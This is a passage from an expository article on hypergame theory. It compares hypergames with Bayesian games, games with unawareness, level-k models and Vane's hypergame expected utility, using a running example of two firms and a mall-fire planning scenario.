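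Another reason Fraser and Hipel needed few levels is that their way of solving a game already includes some foresight. Under their condition of sequential stability, which Ille (2013) explains in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, a player passes up a better option if another player could respond in a way that helps the responder and leaves the first player no better off than before. In the firms' full table, A would like to move from Online to Supplier when B offers the discount. But B could respond with the contract and leave A with nothing, so A stays with Online. Discount is already B's best response to Online, so this outcome is stable for both firms, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Online with Contract is also stable, because A could respond with Supplier if B switched to the discount.

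This kind of foresight means predicting the other side's next move, while the level of a hypergame concerns what that side sees. The two can substitute for each other only if players have time to respond. If B can't sign a contract once A owns the supplier, B's possible response won't deter A.

### Wang, Hipel and Fraser's nested views

Trencsenyi and colleagues credit the 1988 formalism with making Bennett's ideas about players' views of each other's views more precise. A level 0 game, which has no misperception, is a tuple H⁰ = (N, P, S, U, V). N is the set of players, P the actions available to each, S the actions each considers, U the possible outcomes and V the players' preferences. Because P and S are separate, an analyst can represent a firm that could buy a supplier but would never think of doing so.

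A perception function f_i turns any component of the game into player i's image of it. If O(A) is the list of A's options, then

f_B(O(A)) = {Shops, Online}.

B underperceives the list because its image leaves something out. A player who imagines an option that doesn't exist overperceives. In the formalism, any other mismatch, such as getting the order of someone's preferences wrong, is called a misperception.

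Views of views come from applying one function to the result of another. A's image of B's image of the list is

f_AB(O(A)) = f_A(f_B(O(A))).

A second-level hypergame collects the games that result from two such steps and a third-level hypergame those from three. With two players, the eight third-level games reduce to six if players know their own minds, since what A thinks B sees is the same as what A thinks B thinks B sees. When B sees through A's plan, the six views look like this:

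| View | Meaning | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| A | What A sees | 3 |
| AB | What A thinks B sees | 2 |
| ABA | What A thinks B thinks A sees | 2 |
| B | What B sees | 3 |
| BA | What B thinks A sees | 3 |
| BAB | What B thinks A thinks B sees | 2 |

A's mistake is that AB has two rows while B has three. B knows about the mistake because BAB matches AB. The three views that begin with A are the same here as in the second-level version, where A's plan works, so A can't tell which situation it is in. This is the best argument for considering a third level before acting on the second.

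Different authors read these strings in opposite directions. Here, as in Bakker and colleagues' notation, AB is A's view of B's view. Brumley, in *What is a hypergame?*, writes BA for the game that A thinks B is playing, and Kovach and colleagues also put the perceiving player last. Anyone converting a table from one notation to the other can easily attribute a mistake to the wrong player.

### Where the second level begins

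Authors also disagree about what makes a hypergame second-level. In Trencsenyi and colleagues' account of Wang, Hipel and Fraser, at least one player must be aware that others may have different viewpoints. A vague suspicion would meet this condition. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* requires more. A player must become aware of the misperception and be able to reason about the other's game. Bakker and colleagues' condition compares A's own game with A's definite picture of B's game. If A suspects that B has missed something but can't say what, A has no such picture and the analyst can't apply the formula.

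For Trencsenyi, the second level begins when players form separate beliefs about each opponent instead of expecting others to be like themselves. By this test, the two firms are at the second level from the start, even while A assumes that B sees the same table. Bakker and colleagues would still place them at the first level.

The choice of definition changes the results of an analysis. Trencsenyi searches for beliefs that would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. With both players' rankings limited to those of a self-interested, altruistic, hostile or cooperative person, four subjective games qualify. In each, the player is altruistic or cooperative and expects the opponent to be altruistic or cooperative. Pairing these games gives 16 second-level hypergames. The player expects the opponent to share their attitude in only two of the four games, so there are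 only 4 first-level hypergames. Under Bakker and colleagues' definition, all 16 pairs would count as first-level if each player takes their own game for the one everyone sees.

Trencsenyi's second-level hypergame also contains one game per player, while Wang, Hipel and Fraser's contains one for every pair of viewer and viewed. Two studies that report using "the second level" may therefore use models of different sizes and address different questions about what the players knew. The condition on awareness is more useful for the firms, because A knew from the start that B wanted different things, but its decision to buy the supplier for certain depends on knowing that B's table is shorter.

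### When an informed player can be sure of winning

A was certain of success because B had a single best option in its short table. Informed players often can't count on their opponent having only one best option. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) studies how much a secret action is worth when the opponent can learn about it during play.

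Their games take place on a graph, which is a set of positions with arrows between them. Each position belongs to one of two players, who chooses the move from there. One player, the runner, wants to reach a goal, and the other, the guard, wants to keep her from ever reaching it. Both see every move. At the start, the guard doesn't know about some of the runner's actions. The runner knows which ones, so this is a second-level hypergame.

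When the runner uses a secret action, the guard adds it to his list. He may add others too, since someone who sees a person jump five stairs can infer that the person can also jump three or four. The runner knows how he draws these inferences, so she has to decide when a secret action is worth revealing. The model therefore has to track the guard's current beliefs as well as the position.

Kulkarni and Fu distinguish two kinds of guaranteed win. In a sure win, the runner reaches the goal in a finite number of moves whatever the guard does. In an almost-sure win, she reaches it with probability one, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take. With full information, these games have the same winning positions under both standards.

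Their first theorem is that secret actions don't give the runner a sure win from any position where she lacked one with full information. The proof depends on what looks safe to the guard:

1. The more actions the runner has, the more positions she can win from. A guard who knows of fewer actions therefore thinks that more positions are safe for him.
2. Every move that is really safe for him still looks safe, although some dangerous moves now look safe as well.
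3. In any position the runner can't surely win with full information, the guard has at least one move that is really safe.
4. He may happen to choose that move every time, even though he doesn't know why it matters.

The runner can't rule out this lucky guard, so she can't guarantee a win.

The second result assumes that the guard picks at random among all the moves that look safe to him, giving each some positive probability. The runner can then win almost surely from some positions that she would lose if both players had full information. Kulkarni and Fu show this with a game of four positions. At the start, the guard sends the runner either to a corridor, which only leads back to the start, or to a door. She has a secret action that takes her from the door to the goal. The guard thinks she can't reach the goal, so both moves look safe to him.

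If she used the secret action in the corridor, he would learn about it and never send her to the door again. So she returns to the start by an ordinary move and waits for him to pick the door. If he picks it half the time, the chance that he hasn't picked it after ten turns is 1 in 1,024, and that chance keeps shrinking towards zero. He eventually picks it, and she then wins by using the secret action once.

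The firms' example allows a stronger result because its payoffs come in degrees. B thinks the contract would pay 1 and the discount 3, so its ignorance gives it a reason to reject the contract, which would protect it. In Kulkarni and Fu's games, the guard either keeps the runner out or doesn't. His ignorance makes dangerous moves look as good as safe ones but never better, so he has no reason to prefer a dangerous move.

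Kulkarni and Fu also test their algorithms on a game of capture the flag played on a grid of 25 squares. The runner must capture two flags. She can jump over walls and cut fences, but the guard doesn't know this. In one version she can take the flags in any order, and in the other she must take them in a fixed order and avoid colliding with the guard.

| Game positions | Flags in any order | Fixed order, no collisions |
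|---|---|---|
| In total | 6,388 | 4,880 |
| Runner wins with full information | 6,133 | 4,724 |
| Runner has a sure win with secret actions | 6,133 | 4,724 |
| Runner has an almost-sure win with secret actions | 6,370 | 4,868 |

In the first version, secrecy turns 237 of the 255 lost positions (93 per cent) into almost-sure wins. In the second, it turns 144 of 156 (92 per cent). These shares sound large partly because few positions were lost, as the runner could already win from about 96 per cent of positions with the guard fully informed. Tracking what the guard believes raised the number of states in the first version from 6,388 to 9,423, a modest increase of about half. But the experiment has only four possible states of belief, and that number could grow quickly with more secret actions.

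All of the runner's gain depends on the guard choosing at random. A guard who always sends her to the corridor out of habit will never lose, and one who wonders why she keeps coming back might start to do the same. The model doesn't allow for this suspicion, because the guard revises his beliefs only when he sees an action he didn't know about.

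## The case for using Bayesian games instead

In the two firms' hypergames, A is sure either that B sees the same table or that B sees a shorter one. Many game theorists would rather let A be unsure, using a Bayesian game, a kind of model ten years older than Bennett's. They can also argue that Bayesian games already include every hypergame as a special case, so nobody needs a separate theory.

### Harsanyi's types

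The economist Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, started from the problem that leads hypergame analysts to add levels. If two players don't know each other's payoffs, the first player's choice depends on what she expects the second player's payoffs to be, on what she thinks he expects hers to be, and so on without end. If the players' expectations are probabilities, the model needs an infinite series of probability distributions over other probability distributions. Harsanyi replaced the series with a single lottery:

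1. Each player has a list of possible types. A type fixes the player's payoffs and information.
2. Before play, the lottery draws one type for each player. Everyone knows the odds.
3. Each player learns only their own type and uses the odds to work out how likely the others' types are.
4. A strategy names an action for every type. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type's action gives it the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies.

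A game of this kind is called a Bayesian game. Harsanyi's example is two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or finances, or how much the other has found out. The lottery can be hypothetical, standing for the social process that produced these two firms as it would look to an outsider who knew only what both firms know.

Suppose A assigns probability r to B having missed the Supplier row. If B has missed it, B offers the discount as before. If B has seen it, B also knows r. A is willing to mix only if the overall probability of a contract is 1/3. When r is below 2/3, an informed B therefore signs just often enough to bring the overall probability to 1/3. When r is above 2/3, the overall probability stays below 1/3 even if an informed B always signs, so A buys the supplier for certain.

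| Probability that B has missed Supplier | A plays | An informed B signs | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Online 5/7, Supplier 2/7 | 1/3 of the time | 10/3 |
| 1/2 | Online 5/7, Supplier 2/7 | 2/3 of the time | 10/3 |
| 9/10 | Supplier | Always | 9/2 |
| 1 | Supplier | (no informed B) | 5 |

A therefore gains nothing from its suspicion unless it thinks the blind spot is more than 2/3 likely. The first-level hypergame gives A's choice only at r = 0, and the second-level hypergame gives it only at r = 1.

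The best argument for Bayesian games is that, if a hypergame is just a Bayesian game in which every probability is 0 or 1, they can represent the same mistakes and add degrees of doubt wherever the evidence calls for them. Harsanyi's theory also allowed for mistaken beliefs, and the second part of his work includes a numerical example of how to exploit an opponent's erroneous beliefs.

### Rewriting a hypergame

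Sasaki and Kijima proved in 2012 that any hypergame made up of one subjective game per player can be rewritten as a Bayesian game. Sasaki and Kijima do it in four steps:

1. **Players.** If a subjective game leaves someone out, add that person with a single option, "non-participation". The plant operator in the Stuxnet example would then see an attacker who can only stay away.
2. **Options.** Give each player every option that anyone thinks they have. In a subjective game that lacked the option, a player who uses it gets minus infinity, and the others get some constant c.
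3. **Types.** The games now differ only in their payoffs. For each subjective game, create one type of every player.
4. **Beliefs.** Make each type certain that the other players' types see the same game as it does.

The second step follows Harsanyi, who argued that in game theory a player who lacks a strategy is equivalent to one who has it but would never use it because its payoff is always extremely low. B's table therefore gets a third row, while A's stays the same because it already has all the options.

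| | Contract | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Online | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Supplier | −∞, c | −∞, c |

There are four types, one for each player in each subjective game. Types a and b are the real firms, b′ is firm B as a imagines it, and a′ is firm A as b imagines it.

| Type | Table it sees | Opponent it is certain to face | What it does in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Full table | b′ | Online 5/7, Supplier 2/7 |
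| b′ | Full table | a | Contract 1/3, Discount 2/3 |
| b | Short table, extended | a′ | Discount |
| a′ | Short table, extended | b | Online |

Types a and b′ are each certain of facing the other, so they play the equilibrium of the full table. Types b and a′ are also certain of facing each other, and they play the equilibrium of the extended short table, where nobody would choose Supplier. The real firms, types a and b, therefore act as they do in the first-level hypergame. But a and b assign each other probability zero, so each firm is certain that it isn't facing the opponent it actually has.

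Sasaki and Kijima prove their results for pure strategies. The argument also works for the firms' mixed strategies, because each pair of types plays an ordinary game. However, the minus infinity should be replaced with a finite number so that every expected payoff is defined. Any payoff to A below 3 is low enough, since Online then beats Supplier in both columns.

### Which solutions correspond

The first theorem is that a combination of actions is a weak hyper-Nash equilibrium exactly when the Bayesian game has an equilibrium in which the real types take those actions. The proof has two parts. First, adding the missing options to a subjective game does not change its Nash equilibria, because those options have a payoff of minus infinity and a player always has a better one. Second, each type is certain that everyone shares its table, so the types that share a table are in a Bayesian equilibrium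 exactly when their actions are a Nash equilibrium of that table.

The second theorem concerns Sasaki and Kijima's "best response equilibrium", in which each player's action is the best reply, in their own subjective game, to what the others actually do. They replace the types' beliefs in the Bayesian game with an "objective prior" that gives the real types probability one. Every best response equilibrium of the hypergame then corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the Bayesian game. The reverse holds if everyone sees all the players and every option that each player sees for themselves.

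The two firms don't meet that condition, because B doesn't see A's Supplier option. Their hypergame has no best response equilibrium in pure strategies, but the rewritten game has one, Supplier with Discount. A has no better reply to Discount, and B has no reason to switch only because the analyst gave it the same payoff, c, in both cells of the new row. The older stability method also accepted this outcome, but because B doesn't know the outcome exists. In Sasaki and Kijima's own example, the Bayesian game has 48 equilibria of this kind, and 16 of them rely on the same filler payoffs.

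The translation works in only one direction. Many Bayesian games can't be turned into hypergames, and different hypergames can produce the same Bayesian game.

### Nested views without equilibrium

Second-level hypergames also include each player's view of how the others see the game. *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2016) extends the rewriting as Bayesian games to these by creating a type for every view: the game A sees, the game A thinks B sees, the game A thinks B thinks A sees, and so on. Each type is certain that it faces the next type in the chain. The chain never ends, so there are infinitely many types.

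The equilibria of this larger game correspond to a different solution of the hypergame, called subjective rationalizability. Sasaki introduced it in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* (2014) because he saw two faults in the usual method, which finds an equilibrium at the deepest level and works back up. The method assumes that players choose equilibrium actions, which nothing guarantees, and it cuts the chain of views at a particular level, for which there seems to be no good reason.

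An action is subjectively rationalizable for a player if it is a best response, in the player's own game, to an action the opponent might take. That action must in turn be a best response in the game the player thinks the opponent sees, and so on. The players' expectations don't have to agree. In Sasaki's example, Row chooses among a, b and c while Column chooses among x, y and z.

| | x | y | z |
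|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| b | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is Row's table. Row thinks that Column sees the same table, except with Row's payoffs of 2 and 3 in the x column swapped, and that Column takes this version to be common knowledge. The only pure equilibrium of that version is c with z. Under the usual method, Row therefore expects z and chooses c, for a payoff of 1.

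But Column could have good reasons for choosing x or y. In that table, x is best against b, b against y, y against a, and a against x, so an endless chain of best responses can justify either choice. If Row expects x or y, the best response is b, which gives Row 3. Sasaki then supposes that Column hasn't thought of c or z and sees a smaller game in which y is always better than x. Column plays y, so Row gets 3 from b and nothing from c.

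Sasaki proves that the analyst doesn't have to check an infinite chain of views if, from some view downwards, every view contains the same game. The analyst can find the rationalizable actions of that game in the ordinary way and then work back up. In the firms' second-level hypergame, A thinks B believes the short table is common knowledge. B's only rationalizable action in that table is Discount, so A buys the supplier. The method also gives a single answer, Supplier with Contract, in the third-level case, in which B anticipates the plan. At the first level, it only narrows A's choice to Online or Supplier, as ordinary rationalizability did.

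The 2016 theorem also shows that the prediction can depend on how many types the analyst creates. With the 2012 rewriting, the real A has to mix at the first level. With a separate type for every view, it can choose to sell online without mixing, because it expects a B that signs the contract, which expects an A that buys the supplier, which expects a B that discounts, which expects an A that sells online, and so on. The cycle of best responses in the full table becomes an endless chain of types, each with a pure best response to the next, because types that see the same table can now act differently.

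### Whether one lottery can produce the beliefs

Harsanyi's original model requires a common prior, which means that all the players derive their beliefs about types from the same probability distribution. Most work on Bayesian games makes this assumption, but it is hard to reconcile with players who are certain of different things.

At the first level, a common prior exists. A fair coin could pair a with b′ on heads and a′ with b on tails, and every type would then have the right beliefs. But the coin never pairs a with b, the two firms that actually meet. Sasaki and Kijima say that the players' priors in a rewritten hypergame are never consistent. This is true if the lottery over types must produce the real pair, as their definition of the objective prior requires, but not if any lottery is allowed.

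At the second level, there is no such lottery. When A knows about the blind spot and B doesn't, three types are enough to describe their beliefs. Type a is certain of facing b, while b and a′ are each certain of facing the other. If the lottery ever draws a, it must pair a with b, since a is certain of facing b. But then b could not be certain of facing a′. A Bayesian game can still represent these beliefs, but only without a common prior.

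Bayesian games can still be used without a common prior. Harsanyi credits Reinhard Selten with a version that treats every type as a separate player, which works even when the players' beliefs can't be derived from a common prior. If there are finitely many types and actions, an equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem. Kojevnikov and Song (2025) prove in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* that Bayesian equilibria also exist under broad conditions in a more general class of games with mutually inconsistent beliefs.

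A defender of common priors could also change the story slightly, so that B knows about the purchase but thinks A can make it only with probability ε. The lottery then draws the pair (a, b) with probability ε and (a′, b) otherwise. B expects 3(1 − ε) from the discount and 1 + 4ε from the contract, so it offers the discount whenever ε is below 2/7. A buys the supplier if it can and sells online if it can't. If ε is 1/10, the real firms do what they do in the second-level hypergame, and an observer couldn't tell from their choices whether B had overlooked the purchase or taken a reasonable risk.

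### How well the replies hold up

One objection to using Bayesian games is that people in real conflicts don't hold precise probabilities. Bakker and colleagues say that hypergames allow for different perceptions "without considering uncertainty probabilistically", and present this as a feature. The objection has little force against a hypergame rewritten as a Bayesian game, because every probability in it is 0 or 1 and nobody has to estimate any of them. Sasaki and Kijima point out that their results don't require cardinal payoffs either, so an analyst with only rankings can still use them. Harsanyi also doesn't assume that players have numerical probabilities in mind, since he defines a player's subjective probabilities by the choices that player makes.

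The objection is stronger when the probabilities lie in between. A's decision then depends on whether r is above or below 2/3, and that threshold depends on exact payoffs. An analyst may have good reason to avoid a model that needs numbers nobody can supply, but a lack of evidence or convenience doesn't show that Bayesian games can't describe the conflict.

Another reply is that being unaware of an option is different from thinking it would be ruinous. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2024) studies players who are wrong about the game and "don't know that they don't know", and contrasts them with players in Bayesian games, who know that their information is incomplete. But a Bayesian game can also contain a player who is unknowingly wrong, because type b is certain of a false picture. The paper also uses a similar device to add missing strategies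 to a game, giving every player one point less than the lowest payoff already in it. In B's short table, this would fill the Supplier row with zeros.

The difference matters once A has made its move. Under the rewritten table, B would believe that A has just ruined itself, while a real B would probably see at once that the purchase was clever. Bayes' rule can't correct this belief, because it is undefined for an event that had probability zero. Sasaki and Kijima accept that the rewriting may fail when players can react with "I didn't think of that!" The version with ε avoids this problem, but it lets B ask a lawyer beforehand to block the purchase, which B couldn't do if it had never thought of the purchase. The rewriting is therefore harmless for a single choice between the contract and the discount, but the objection to it is mathematical when the game includes precautions or later moves.

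Hypergames themselves solve only part of this problem. As Sasaki and Kijima note, a missing row doesn't show whether B never thought of the option or considered it and left it out. An ordinary hypergame also doesn't specify what payoffs B will put in the row after learning of the option.

The rewriting also relies on players trusting each other to be rational. Hu and Stuart (2002), in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, show that, without common belief in rationality, replacing missing strategies with terrible payoffs may not preserve what follows from the players' beliefs. In the example of the firms, the analyst could add a Supplier row that is ruinous for A but keeps B's true payoffs of 5 and 0. B would then sign the contract if it thought there was more than a 2/7 chance that A would choose Supplier, and otherwise expected Online. B did not face this risk in the original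 short table. This is also a mathematical limit, although Hu and Stuart describe a model of beliefs that does preserve these implications.

Sasaki and Kijima defend hypergames partly on the grounds that they have solutions with no counterpart among the existing Bayesian ones. One example is the strong hyper-Nash equilibrium, which must be an equilibrium of every subjective game. But if everyone sees the same players, it is a Bayesian equilibrium of the 2012 rewriting in which all types of a player act alike. The firms have no such equilibrium because type a sometimes buys the supplier and type a′ never does. Hypergame theory drew attention to the useful condition that all types act alike, but a Bayesian theorist could add it in one line.

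They also argue that hypergames take less work, and Kulkarni and Fu give the same reason for choosing one. At the first level, the saving is mostly in writing down the model. A Bayesian game with five players would need 25 types, but these form five groups of five, and each group plays one of the five subjective games that a hypergame analyst also has to solve. The saving can be larger with nested views. An analyst can merge types that see the same game and hold the same beliefs, but merged types have to act alike, which can rule out actions that subjective rationalizability would allow. Sasaki's shortcut avoids the infinite list without this restriction.

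### Games with unawareness

Other game theorists kept the idea that players can overlook things but added rules for what happens when they learn of them. Their models, called games with unawareness, specify which game each player sees at each point. Yossi Feinberg developed one version, Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo another, and Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper a third.

Sasaki's *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* adapts an example from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. A woman and a man separately choose which concert to attend. Her payoff is listed first.

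| | Bach | Stravinsky | Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

He doesn't know about the Mozart concert. She knows he doesn't, and can tell him about it before they choose, though telling him lowers her payoff. If she tells him, his game gains a row and column for Mozart, and he goes to Mozart whatever she does. If she says nothing, he chooses between Bach and Stravinsky, and she has to guess which.

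With a cost below 1, her only rationalizable plan is to tell him and go to Mozart. Between 1 and 3, she might also keep quiet and go to Bach, hoping to find him there. If she keeps quiet, her best reply earns her an average of at least 3/4 whatever she believes about his choice, so she won't tell him if the cost exceeds 13/4. (Sasaki's text puts this limit at 10/3, but the payoffs give 13/4.)

A second-level hypergame could describe what the two of them know before she speaks. The new framework also models her choice of what he will know and how he will act afterwards. The two firms face a simpler version of her problem. If A says nothing about the supplier, it expects 5, the highest payoff in its table, so any cost of speaking is enough to keep it quiet.

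This framework models the moment of discovery more directly than either a first-level hypergame or its Bayesian rewriting, but it takes more work. Sasaki calls the general version "too complicated to be presented here" and uses a special case in which only one player lacks awareness and every message is believed. The less informed player is also right about the payoffs of everything he can see, so the special case wouldn't cover the couple who each misjudged what the other liked. A basic hypergame does.

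### Models that vary the depth of reasoning

Level-k models explain surprise by assuming that all the players see the same game but some think further ahead than others. A level-0 player chooses without thinking strategically, often by picking at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy models are similar, except that each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

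If level-0 firms choose each option with equal probability, the full table gives these choices:

| Level of reasoning | A plays | B plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online | Contract |
| 2 | Online | Discount |
| 3 | Supplier | Discount |
| 4 | Supplier | Contract |

When a level-3 A meets a level-2 B, A buys the supplier, B offers the discount, and the payoffs are (5, 0). The second-level hypergame gives the same result because B has never thought of the purchase. In the level-k model, B knows that A could buy the supplier but expects A to sell online. B assumes A is a level-1 player, and selling online is the best response to a B that chooses at random.

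Trencsenyi and colleagues describe level-k and cognitive hierarchy models as simpler and less expressive than hypergames, with little insight into why players reason differently. The simplicity is also an advantage, because the analyst needs only one payoff table and a guess about each player's depth of reasoning, and doesn't have to reconstruct what anyone overlooked. But the guess about how level-0 players behave affects the predicted choices at every higher level, and the model can't represent a player who is unaware of one of the available actions.

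The two explanations differ on what B would have done if someone had mentioned the supplier to it. In the hypergame, this would have changed B's table and might have led it to sign the contract. In the level-k model, B already knew about the supplier and would still have offered the discount. So if minutes of a meeting showed that B's managers discussed the purchase and decided A wouldn't try it, that would support the level-k account over the hypergame.

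## The case for planning from one player's side

An adviser to A may have to recommend a move without knowing whether B has missed the supplier. To use a first-level or second-level hypergame, the adviser must first settle on one answer. Around 2000, Russell Vane and Paul Lehner proposed a form of hypergame analysis in which the adviser keeps several guesses about the opponent's reasoning, weights each one, and looks for the plan that does well against all of them together.

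*Using Hypergames to Increase Planned Payoff and Reduce Risk* (Vane and Lehner, 2002) describes how an agent can choose a plan in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent combines its own payoffs with its assessment of the opponent's intentions and unpredictability. The method borrows from decision theory, which assigns probabilities to whatever the decision-maker can't control.

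Vane (2005), in *Planning for Terrorist-Caused Emergencies*, complains that game theory gives only one answer for each scenario, the one suited to facing an omniscient opponent, so a planner who knows something about the real opponent cannot use that knowledge. The complaint is fair for equilibrium play but not for Bayesian games, which also let A weigh several possible Bs.

### The parts of the table

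The hypergame normal form is a payoff table with extra rows and columns for one player's beliefs about the other. It has four parts:

1. The full game, as the planner knows it.
2. A list of strategies the opponent might be using, each written as probabilities over the opponent's options.
3. A weight on each of these strategies. The weights add up to 1, and any weight the planner doesn't assign goes to the opponent's equilibrium strategy in the full game.
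4. The planner's own candidate plans.

Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B is unaware of Supplier, and so plays Discount, or that B sees the whole table and plays its full-information mix. The first three parts then look like this, with only A's payoffs shown:

| Weight | | Contract | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | B has missed Supplier | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | B sees the full table | 1/3 | 2/3 |
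| | Weighted summary | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| | A's payoff from Shops | 2 | 1 |
| | A's payoff from Online | 4 | 3 |
| | A's payoff from Supplier | 0 | 5 |

A gets the summary row by multiplying each strategy by its weight and adding the results. The contract, for example, has probability 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Kovach and colleagues point out that an option stays in the table even when the planner thinks the opponent will never use it. A can therefore still see how a contract would affect each of its plans.

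A planner can get the opponent's possible strategies from several sources. A got the first by solving the two-row table. In a rock-paper-scissors example, Trencsenyi and colleagues take one from records of online play. A planner can also use judgement.

In principle, the list of views the opponent might hold could be very long. Kovach (2016), in *A Temporal Framework for Hypergame Analysis of Cyber Physical Systems*, defines a subgame as the full table with some rows or columns removed, and gives Vane's formula for counting the subgames of a given size. Adding the counts for every size gives 21 for the firms' small table, including the table itself, and 465 for a table with five rows and four columns. Kovach expects planners to end up with only a few, because time and memory are limited and leaders tend to reduce a situation to a handful of courses of action. A short list keeps the work manageable,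 but it may leave out the view the opponent actually holds.

Vane considered four kinds of plan. Equilibrium play means using the planner's equilibrium strategy in the full game, whatever the weights. Modelling the opponent means choosing the best response to the weighted beliefs. Picking a subgame means playing the planner's part in the equilibrium of the smaller game that the opponent seems to be playing. Weighting subgames means mixing that plan with equilibrium play, in proportion to the weights.

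| Plan | What A does | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | Online 5/7, Supplier 2/7 | 145/42 (3.45) | 20/7 (2.86) |
| Modelling the opponent | Supplier | 25/6 (4.17) | 0 |
| Picking a subgame | Online | 19/6 (3.17) | 3 |
| Weighting subgames | Online 6/7, Supplier 1/7 | 139/42 (3.31) | 23/7 (3.29) |

Picking a subgame is an odd choice here, because A then does exactly what an unaware B expects and makes no use of what A knows about the third row.

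Kovach and colleagues also grade plans by effectiveness. A plan is fully effective if it does better than equilibrium play against the weighted beliefs and at least as well as equilibrium play against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Supplier passes both tests, since it earns 25/6 against the weighted beliefs and matches equilibrium play by earning 10/3 against B's full-information mix. But the second test is very weak in this game, because every combination of Online and Supplier earns 10/3 against that mix. A fully effective plan can therefore still leave A with nothing if B signs the contract, so the method needs a separate measure of risk.

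### The fear of being outguessed

Vane's measure is called hypergame expected utility, or HEU:

HEU = (1 − g) × EV + g × WC

EV is the plan's expected payoff under the weighted beliefs, WC is its worst-case payoff, and g, a number from 0 to 1, represents the fear of being outguessed. The planner trusts the beliefs completely at g = 0 and considers only the worst case at g = 1.

In the 2005 paper, Vane defines an option's worst case as the lowest value in its row of the table. This definition is clear for a single option, but A's equilibrium mix uses two rows. Kovach and colleagues define the worst case as the expected payoff if the opponent picks the right counter-strategy, which also works for mixes. A's equilibrium mix earns 5/7 × 4 + 2/7 × 0 = 20/7 against a contract and 25/7 against a discount, so its worst case is 20/7.

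If we instead defined the mix's worst case as the lowest single payoff it could produce, that worst case would be 0, the same as Supplier's. Supplier would then have the higher HEU at every g below 1, and HEU would not count the benefit to A of hiding its move.

With the expected-payoff definition, Supplier and the equilibrium mix are equally good when

(1 − g) × 25/6 = (1 − g) × 145/42 + g × 20/7,

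which gives g = 0.2. Below that, A should buy the supplier. We can check this against the earlier result that A should buy only if the probability of a contract is below 1/3. If B counters the purchase with probability 0.2 and otherwise follows the weighted beliefs, the probability of a contract is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 1/3.

Above 0.2 the equilibrium mix is better than Supplier, but A can do better still by selling online with probability 5/6 and buying the supplier with probability 1/6, which earns 10/3 on average whatever B does.

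| g | Supplier | Equilibrium mix | Online 5/6, Supplier 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.17 | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 3.39 | 3.33 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 3.15 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.86 | 3.33 |

This happens because the firms' game isn't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, no plan guarantees more than the equilibrium strategy, so a planner who is fearful enough should always return to it. In the firms' game, A's equilibrium mix keeps B indifferent, but another strategy would guarantee A more.

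Trencsenyi and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors table gives a zero-sum example. The planner gives weight 1/2 to an opponent who can't play Scissors, 1/4 to one who follows the frequencies from online play, and 1/4 to one who picks all three moves equally often. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, Paper earns about 0.25 on average under these beliefs and −1 at worst. The equilibrium, which is to play all three moves equally often, always earns 0. Paper is better when g is below about 0.2. Above that, no plan beats the equilibrium.

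### A fire in a shopping mall

Vane illustrates the method with an imaginary fire that terrorists have started in a shopping mall on a Saturday night. They may be waiting to ambush the firefighters, with or without a suicide bomber. The planner scores five possible responses against four enemy tactics, from −1 for the least harm to −5 for the most. Vane then lists kinds of attacker, such as a lone actor or a cell willing to fight, and estimates how often each would use each tactic. The table contains no payoffs for the attackers.

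The summary gives a 69 per cent chance of a fire alone when a lone actor has a weight of 0.6 and three other kinds of opponent share the rest. The best response is a cautious approach with police and a SWAT team. It does at least as well as three of the other four responses against every tactic, so the only other response worth considering is to send firefighters straight in.

| Response | Fire alone (69%) | Ambush (9%) | Bomber (21.5%) | Both (0.5%) | Expected score |
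|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters rush in | −1 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −2.24 |
| Cautious, with police and SWAT | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.095 |

The cautious response has the better expected score and the better worst case, so it is the better choice at every value of g, and the planner doesn't have to estimate g.

But the SWAT team is expensive, so Vane adds an option to check with mall guards and cameras first. If their reports raise the weight on a lone actor to 0.9, the chance of an ambush without a bomber falls from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. Rushing in then has a slightly better expected score, −1.98 against −2.01, but by the HEU formula it is the better plan only if g is below about 0.015. Vane therefore recommends rushing in only to a commander who is very sure.

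A further adjustment makes rushing in look even worse. Vane calls a plan brittle if many things have to go right for it to work, and robust if there are several ways to carry it out. When g is 0.2, the worst case gets a weight of 0.36 for a brittle plan and 0.04 for a robust one. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the paper doesn't base the numbers on evidence about how often plans fail.

The payoffs are also rough guesses, and Vane apologises for writing them without deep knowledge of firefighting. If each −5 in the table were −4.5, rushing in would have the better expected score, though only by 0.01, even before anyone checked the cameras. With the worst case factored in, caution would still score better at any g above about 0.007. So in this example, considering the worst case makes the advice less sensitive to the planner's guesses.

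### What the planner gains and gives up

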